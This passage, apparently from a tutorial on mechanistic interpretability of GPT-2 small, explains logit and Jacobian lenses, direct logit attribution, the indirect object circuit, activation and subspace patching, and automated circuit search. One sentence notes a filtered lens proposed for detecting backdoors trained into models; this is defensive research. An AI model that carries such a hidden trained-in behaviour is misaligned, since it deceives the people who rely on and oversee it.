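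The tuned lens is therefore a good way to find how early the model's answer becomes predictable. The logit lens, despite its distortions, tests more directly what the layers have already written in output form. Gurnee and colleagues' evidence comes from a far larger model. GPT-2 small has only twelve layers, so it may have fewer hidden intermediate steps to miss.

### Direct logit attribution

A lens decodes the whole residual stream. Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to the output of a single layer or head (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

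For two competing tokens, the contribution of a component that writes the vector v is

contribution = d · v / σ

where d is the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", adjusted for the final LayerNorm's learned scale, and σ is that LayerNorm's standard deviation.

Imagine a model whose stream has only four numbers, with d = (1, −1, 0, 0) and three components that write to the last position:

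| Component | Vector written | Dot product with d | Contribution (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, −3, 0, 0) | 6 | +3 |
| Head B | (1, −1, 2, −2) | 2 | +1 |
| MLP C | (−2, 2, 0, 0) | −4 | −2 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | +2 |

The logit difference is 2, so the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of "Mary". Head A contributes most of the support for "Mary", head B adds a little, and MLP C reduces it. Half of what head B writes has no effect on this comparison because it lies in the last two coordinates, though it might affect the logits of other tokens.

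Here σ comes from the complete vector (2, −2, 2, −2), and the method keeps it frozen at that value, so the contributions don't predict the effect of removing a component. Without head A, the sum is (−1, 1, 2, −2). Attribution predicts a new logit difference of 2 − 3 = −1. But the shorter vector has a standard deviation of only 1.58, and the actual difference is −2 / 1.58 = −1.26. (In a model retrained without LayerNorm, there is no σ and this discrepancy disappears.)

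The frozen scale also explains why attribution and the logit lens can disagree about the same vector. The lens divides by the stream's standard deviation at the layer it reads, about 2 after layer 0 of GPT-2 small, while attribution always divides by the final value of almost 16. Suppose an early head writes a vector whose dot product with d is 16. The logit lens after layer 0 shows a shift of about 8 towards "Mary", while direct logit attribution gives a shift of only about 1.

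### When attributions mislead

A more serious problem arises when later components erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a head in layer 3 writes a vector worth +3 towards "Mary" because a head in layer 5 uses it, and an MLP in layer 8 then erases it by writing the exact opposite. Attribution gives the layer 3 head +3 and the MLP −3. Together they favour neither name, but the scores are easily read as showing that the head supports "Mary" and the MLP supports "John".

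If an experimenter deletes the head, the MLP has nothing to erase and no longer writes its −3. The head's direct effect on the answer is therefore zero, although its score was +3. If the MLP erases only 60% of the vector, the head's lasting contribution is 1.2, and its individual score overstates that by a factor of 2.5.

The logit lens can show signs of such cases, since "Mary" would rise after layer 3 and fall after layer 8. But a component that actually favours "John" would produce the same fall. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to remove the head and check whether the MLP's output changes. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of erasure, so it isn't clear how much erasure affects attributions in GPT-2 small.

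Attribution can also give an important component a low score. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) discusses heads whose output starts to favour the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. The direct score misses these heads because it measures only the direct path from the head to the unembedding. Putting the tuned lens's matrix into the formula gives d · (Aₗv) / σ, which accounts for how later layers transform a vector on average. The paper notes that this doesn't help with these heads, since no fixed matrix can reproduce what a nonlinear MLP does.

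### Later lenses

Several methods extend the basic idea. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, describe Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a separate prompt and lets a language model continue the text. If the vector stands for "UK", the continuation may mention a country. The method needs no training and its answer can be longer than one token, but if the answer makes no sense, the problem could be in the vector, the prompt or the model that interprets the vector. Goswami and Bompilwar also mention Future Lens, which tries to predict several later tokens from a single vector.

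The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the one that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in Anthropic's July 2026 paper. It estimates how a small change to the stream at layer l would change the final stream, at the same position or a later one. In GPT-2 small, these effects form a matrix of 768 × 768 numbers, the Jacobian, which differs from one text to another. The method averages it over many texts and positions to get a single matrix Jₗ for each layer:

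J-lensₗ(xₗ) = softmax(E · LN(Jₗxₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens. It also resembles the tuned lens without its constant. However, the tuned lens learns the matrix that best predicts the output, even if it does so partly from correlations, whereas Jₗ measures the average effect of changing the vector. Because Jₗ includes effects on later positions, the J-lens can show a word that the model may use later but isn't about to write.

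Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens by averaging over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were enough for it to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. On all six of their sets of prompts, the J-lens found the known intermediate concept most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they see as a consequence of its purpose. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

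These experiments used Claude models, but anyone can try the method on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top token from layer 22 to layer 24. This comparison uses a single prompt, chosen because its intermediate step is known. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page has ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

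Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens can express only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that it works best within a certain range of layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a filtered version, the J++-lens, for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

The J-lens has done badly on GPT-2 so far. A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, compares it with the logit lens at 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The logit lens did better at every layer of the small model and at all but one layer of the medium one, where the J-lens was ahead by one rank, 220 to 221. More data and four other checks didn't change the outcome.

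The post presents this as evidence against the claim that the J-lens corrects for mismatched coordinates in early layers. The strength of that evidence depends on what the lenses had to find. If the target was the next token, the J-lens would be expected to do worse than the logit lens, as it did on that measure in Claude. A fairer test would use prompts on which GPT-2 small has been shown to go through an unspoken intermediate step, and check which lens finds that step.

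## Tracing one behaviour by intervention: the indirect object circuit

A lens can show that "Mary" has overtaken "John" by some layer, but not which components that change depends on. To find out, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used such interventions to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

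### Four kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is zero ablation. A researcher runs the model, sets one head's output to zero, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the new logit difference between "Mary" and "John". But zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add nearly the same vector to every text, and later layers may rely on that vector as a constant. Deleting it then causes damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

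Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what the prompts share and loses what varies between them, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes. If the reference prompts are other IOI sentences, the average loses the particular names. But every IOI sentence repeats one name, so the average still contains the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs to solve the task.

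Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of prompts from the same 15 templates, each prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, David gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, no answer is better than another. They averaged the activations separately for each template, because the fifth word might be a name in one template and a verb in another.

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt, instead of with an average. Here too, the result depends on the choice of prompts. Two sentences that differ only in the order of the names isolate the effect of order, while a second sentence with three new names changes both which names appear and whether one is repeated.

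A patched head can affect the answer directly or by way of any later component. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver, such as the query of head 9.9 or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. MLPs and LayerNorms recompute as usual.
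3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, replace only the receiver with the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through a third head but leaves routes through MLPs open. Each result is an average over more than 200 sentence pairs.

### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the end of the network and looked for heads that directly affect the logits. Only a few had a strong effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the final "to" greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

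The first three are the name movers. On average they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. The more they attend to a name, the more their output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 in 500 sentences. Together with the copying test described earlier, this supports the view that they read "Mary" and write it into the stream at "to". Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but write the opposite vector, which lowers the logit of the right answer.

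The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The preference must come from the query at the final "to". The name movers' values only supply the name to be copied, and the key at "Mary" can't encode which name will repeat because the mask hides later words from that position.

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They give the second "John" on average 51% of their attention and write the result to the final "to", where the name movers' queries read it.

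Their output could steer the name movers in two ways. A token signal would mean "avoid John", wherever that name appears. A position signal would mean "avoid the name in that place", whatever the name is. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. Replacing both names with random ones, in the same pattern, keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Starting the sentence with "When John and Mary" reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these mean logit differences:

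| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. A simple sum fits the table fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed token signal. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, so the two signals contribute almost independently. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. It seems to encode relative position, because patching from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both mentions of "John" later by the same amount, left the logit difference at 3.57, against 3.56 before.

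The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output carries information about the position of the first. Earlier heads must have written that information at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two pairs of heads that do this. The duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

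An induction head would normally help predict that "went" comes next again. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in both groups' outputs from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting fall in logit difference was at least 88% of the fall from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, since its vector already contains the name.

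Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which in this circuit are 2.2 and 4.11. At "went", these two heads record that the previous token was "John". On random token sequences, they attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model.

In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

| Position | Heads | Mainly attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | 2.2, 4.11 (previous-token) | First "John" | The preceding word was "John" |
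| Second "John" | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 (duplicate-token) | First "John" | This name has occurred before, and where |
| Second "John" | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 (induction) | "went" | The same information, by another route |
| Final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition) | Second "John" | Avoid "John" and avoid its position |
| Final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name movers) | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
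| Final "to" | 10.7, 11.10 (negative name movers) | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns than the others in their classes, and Wang and colleagues found them through their effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys. The evidence is also weaker for what the duplicate-token heads write than for what the name movers write. The researchers didn't have time to check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy position information.

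Eight backup heads, discussed below, bring the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The circuit uses each head at only one position, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

### Testing the circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

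A circuit can score well on this measure, faithfulness, and still be wrong. A "naive" circuit of 13 heads, without the negative name movers, the backup heads or the three less distinct heads, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Yet the negative name movers are clearly active on the task, since removing both of them from the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07. A circuit can therefore match the full model while leaving out some heads that help and others that hurt, because their effects cancel.

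A second test, completeness, asks whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same heads. If F is the average logit difference and K is a set of heads to remove, the incompleteness is

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms, each sufficient for the same task. A circuit containing only the first would be perfectly faithful. But if we removed the first mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail, while the model would still perform the task using the second.

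When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, but the naive circuit did not. They then used a greedy algorithm to search for the most damaging sets. At each step, it drew a few heads at random from the circuit and added to K the one that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. It found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The naive circuit did about as badly in this search.

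One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why removing sets like this affects the circuit and the model so differently. The model must have other ways to do the task that the circuit lacks, and they show up only when particular combinations of heads are removed.

The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no useless heads. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some reduced version of the circuit. This threshold is low enough to include heads of very unequal importance. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed. Restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01, while restoring head 7.3 alone raised it to 0.43.

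The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence introducing John and Mary and the one in which John gives Mary something. The wrong name got the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences, and the mean logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

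This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it doesn't show that these 26 heads are responsible, since any mechanism that detects repeated names would produce the same error. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the example without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis of ordinary IOI sentences doesn't cover.

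### Backup heads and copy suppression

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads normally supply the answer. Path patching in the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over much of their role.

Wang and colleagues took the eight heads with the largest direct effects, above an arbitrary cut-off of 2%, that didn't already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names about equally, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. The negative heads also changed, and 10.7 even began to favour the right name.

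Such compensation is a problem for ablation, because a head that matters a great deal in the intact model can still seem dispensable when removed. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so a model trained with it has to cope with missing parts. They didn't test the idea, and *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists it as an open question.

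The walkthrough also raises the question of whether the negative name movers are ever useful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) answers this for head 10.7 by studying it on OpenWebText. Earlier layers tend to predict a word that is already in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In IOI sentences, the word that earlier heads have copied happens to be the right answer, so the same behaviour looks like a mistake.

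The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's output to represent each source token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the query produced when the model predicts a token matches that token's key better than any other key.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else from it. The reduced head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the stream at the current position predicted most strongly, and could write only the part of its output that lowered the logit of the token it had read. They measured how far this shifted the model's predictions, using KL divergence, and compared the result with fully ablating the head's direct effect:

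share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(ablated head)

The answer was 76.9%, averaged over ordinary text. This account of one head is unusually broad, but it doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression also accounts for part of the compensation. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress, and the logit difference recovers without any head replacing the name movers. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and summed the changes in the direct contributions of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

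The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, so removing the name movers lets them attend to it more. Removing the "Mary" unembedding direction from the signal they receive hardly affected most of them, so they must respond to something the name movers write besides the prediction of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues did not identify what that is.

They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this part of the compensation, though it could still explain the backup heads.

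### Whether the model repairs itself

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the compensating heads are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the name movers, and that ablation only releases that opposition. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that some heads are inactive until others fail.

An ablation can't settle the question, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. The experimenters therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They took pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from their value on one sentence to their value on the other. The dose λ is 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint, where the output favours neither name, and −1 for a complete swap. At each dose they measured how much a later head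 contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint, and γ measures how strongly the name movers affect that contribution. A negative γ means the head supports the right name less when the name movers support it more. If a head acted only after the name movers had failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise sharply.

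The intervention could affect ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of them responded linearly, with slopes reliably different from zero, all negative. One of these, 11.6, is not in the published circuit. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Head 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because it receives much of the name movers' signal through 10.7. When the experimenters moved 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost straight.

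For head 10.7, this agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account, since a head that suppresses predictions should suppress strong ones more. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads. Two of them, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero, although both had behaved like name movers in the 2022 study. One difference may be that the dose experiment left name mover 10.0 working normally, while Wang and colleagues had removed all three name movers.

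The experimenters checked the lines on two doses they hadn't used for fitting. Both lay between doses they had used, so the check supports a smooth response more than a strictly linear one. In the paper's main experiments on four much larger models, a slightly curved fit predicted the extra doses better than the straight line. A smooth response still counts against a sudden switch.

The dose scale also shows that mean ablation can disturb one head much more than another. Replacing a name mover's output with its average gives a mean dose of about 0, but the dose varies between sentence pairs. For head 9.6, 40% of pairs received a dose outside the normal range of −1 to 1, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

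### Patching part of an activation

A head or MLP can write several pieces of information at once, so replacing its whole output is a blunt test. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1. To patch from prompt A into prompt B:

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a and b are the activations on the two prompts. The position signal is a natural target, since it only has to distinguish the first name from the second, and one direction could be enough for that.

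Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small at the final "to". They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the answer. They searched among the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP and, separately, in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names:

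| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries cannot read | 128% | 63.1% |

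A fall of 100% would make the average logit difference between the two names zero. The first two rows are hard to reconcile if the MLP carries the position signal, because replacing one direction removes almost half of the logit difference, while replacing all 3,072 neurons, which also replaces that direction, slightly increases it.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a toy network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, so its output is x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This is the intended output,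 but the patch produces it by changing the second number, which the network never uses when it runs normally.

An MLP's second matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. A search can combine a direction in that space that happens to track the order of the names with a dormant direction that would influence the answer if activated. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding one is not evidence that training stored the position signal there.

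The direction in the residual stream is much more convincing. The S-inhibition heads write along it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes which of the two names the name movers select. Every update at the final "to" also passes through the stream, so no earlier component can carry the signal around the patch.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation may also lie partly in dimensions that the next matrix ignores, because nothing forces real activations to avoid them. In the toy network, the third number clearly carries the signal. But when they removed the ineffective part of that direction, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject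 the correct direction too.

That calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened vector. Restoring its length to 1, as the formula for subspace patching requires, makes the output 5 again. But this also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network.

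They also object that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. On a comparable measure, they report about 85% for Alpaca, a larger model, on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component needn't switch the answer to be important, since several usually contribute to the same signal.

For someone tracing how GPT-2 small normally finds "Mary", the failure of the whole-MLP patch matters more than the choice of word. The direction in the residual stream shows what the model normally does, while the MLP direction shows only what an intervention could make it do. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) guards against this problem by patching only in the residual stream and by choosing subspaces that vary almost independently, rather than those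 with the largest effect on the answer.

### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only heads can move a name from one position to another. They left all twelve MLPs running when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

Knocking out all of those MLPs except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher probability. Path patching also lets effects pass through MLPs, so a link between two heads in the circuit may include processing by several MLPs that the diagram doesn't show.

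The researchers didn't explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the model encodes the relative position that those heads pass on. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Variengien, one of the researchers, lists the role of the MLPs as a broad and hard open question. His co-researcher Conmy notes in the same walkthrough that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, solves the task through a composition of MLPs.

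## Automated circuit search and other tasks traced in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. Conmy, who had worked on that project, then helped to automate the most repetitive part of the process. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it, decides how finely to divide the model, then patches repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step. People still have to work out what the remaining components do.

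### Removing one connection at a time

ACDC tests the connections between components. The input to head 9.9, for example, is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so an experimenter can change one term in that sum while leaving every other component's input alone. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Of these, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the unembedding.

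Like path patching, the algorithm needs a second set of prompts in which the behaviour is absent. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the second set and save all activations.
2. Start at the output and visit the components in reverse order.
3. For each connection into the current component, substitute the saved value, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the original prompts.
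4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model. If the removal raised it by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out. Otherwise restore it.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The circuit can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests connections. If two heads send the same information to a third, removing either connection alone changes little, so ACDC drops the one it tests first. The other then becomes essential and stays, so the finished circuit shows only one of the model's two routes. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one task, in a model smaller than GPT-2 small.

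### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC may have to run the model more than 32,000 times, once for each connection. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects from derivatives. If an earlier component writes the vector a on the original prompt and a′ on the second one, the estimated effect of patching its connection to a later component is

change in metric ≈ (a′ − a) · (derivative of the metric with respect to the later component's input)

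This is the first term of a Taylor series, so it assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate measured on the original prompt. One run on each prompt gives a and a′, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives, so three passes replace the 32,491 separate runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the technique also needs less human supervision.

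Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). It scores every connection and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. Individual scores can be poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and tended to be about twice as large.

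Attribution patching uses a straight-line estimate, which can miss an effect entirely where the metric is locally flat. Suppose the metric equals z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. Patching z from 3 to 0 lowers the metric by 1, but the derivative at z = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input matters. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the derivative for each blend and uses the average. If z changes linearly with the blend, five steps give derivatives at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The first derivative is 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still too small, but the connection no longer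 looks irrelevant.

Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. Ordinary attribution patching can't use it because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero.

### Learning which parts to keep

A different approach treats the search as an optimisation problem. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from earlier work on pruning, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1 and replaces the component's output with

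mask × original output + (1 − mask) × output on the second prompt

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's. A penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0, and at the end the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Optimising all the masks together can capture components that work jointly, but it can also find circuits that aren't there. On a task about repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues ran the search methods on a small trained model and on a version with its weights reset. Subnetwork probing could also improve its score on the reset network, which had no learned mechanism to find, particularly when it replaced outputs with zeros.

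All of these methods start from a chosen task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) starts without a task and ranks heads by how varied their outputs remain during training. Xu then looks for heads with a particular attention pattern, ablates them, and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The ranking needs checkpoints saved during training, which OpenAI never released for GPT-2 small. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in Xu's experiments is a separate model trained on a different dataset, FineWeb.

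### How well the searches recover published circuits

Conmy and colleagues checked the algorithms against circuits already found by hand. They varied each method's threshold and scored how well it separated the connections in the published circuit from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison includes a head importance score, which is attribution patching applied to whole components, except that it takes absolute values.

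| Task | Replacement values | Metric | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Second prompt | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| IOI | Second prompt | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| IOI | Zeros | KL divergence | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Greater-than | Second prompt | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Greater-than | Second prompt | Probability difference | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
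| Greater-than | Zeros | KL divergence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With KL divergence and values from the second prompt, ACDC does best on both tasks. In one greater-than run, it kept 68 connections, all in the published circuit and including all five types of component. But changing only the metric lowers its score on that task to below 0.5.

Selecting for a high logit difference is a particular problem on IOI because the search discards the negative name mover heads, whose removal raises the logit difference. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

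EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tested. Its estimates of each connection's effect are rough, but to build a circuit, a method only has to rank the important connections near the top. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the connections EAP kept worked better than EAP alone, at least on the documentation task.

The published circuits are an imperfect standard, however, because an algorithm that corrects a mistake in one receives a lower score. Conmy and colleagues expect the IOI circuit, which has 1,041 connections in this representation, to include some unnecessary connections and omit some important ones.

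Hanna and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness directly, comparing EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six GPT-2 small tasks, including IOI, greater-than, matching capitals to countries and subject-verb agreement. They looked for circuits that kept 1 to 2% of the model's connections and recovered at least 85% of its performance. EAP and EAP-IG both chose many of the same components as the published circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP ones, and more faithful on many tasks. Exact patching sometimes beat both. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack a connection that the others depend on.

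### A benchmark for circuit search

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, tries to make such comparisons consistent. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. An f of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model.

Researchers had been using faithfulness both to find components that help with a task and to find circuits that reproduce the model's behavior, so the benchmark has a measure for each purpose. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), for the first, is the average of f over circuits of all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD), for the second, is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best. If leaving out a negative name mover raises f to 1.2, the CPR improves but the CMD gets worse.

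In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and interpolates between these points. The table below gives CMD scores on IOI for two models. The last column shows how well each method picked out the true connections in a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit (1 is perfect). "Counterfactual" means the replacement values came from a second prompt.

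| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen2.5 0.5B, CMD | Known circuit, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimised constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
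| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
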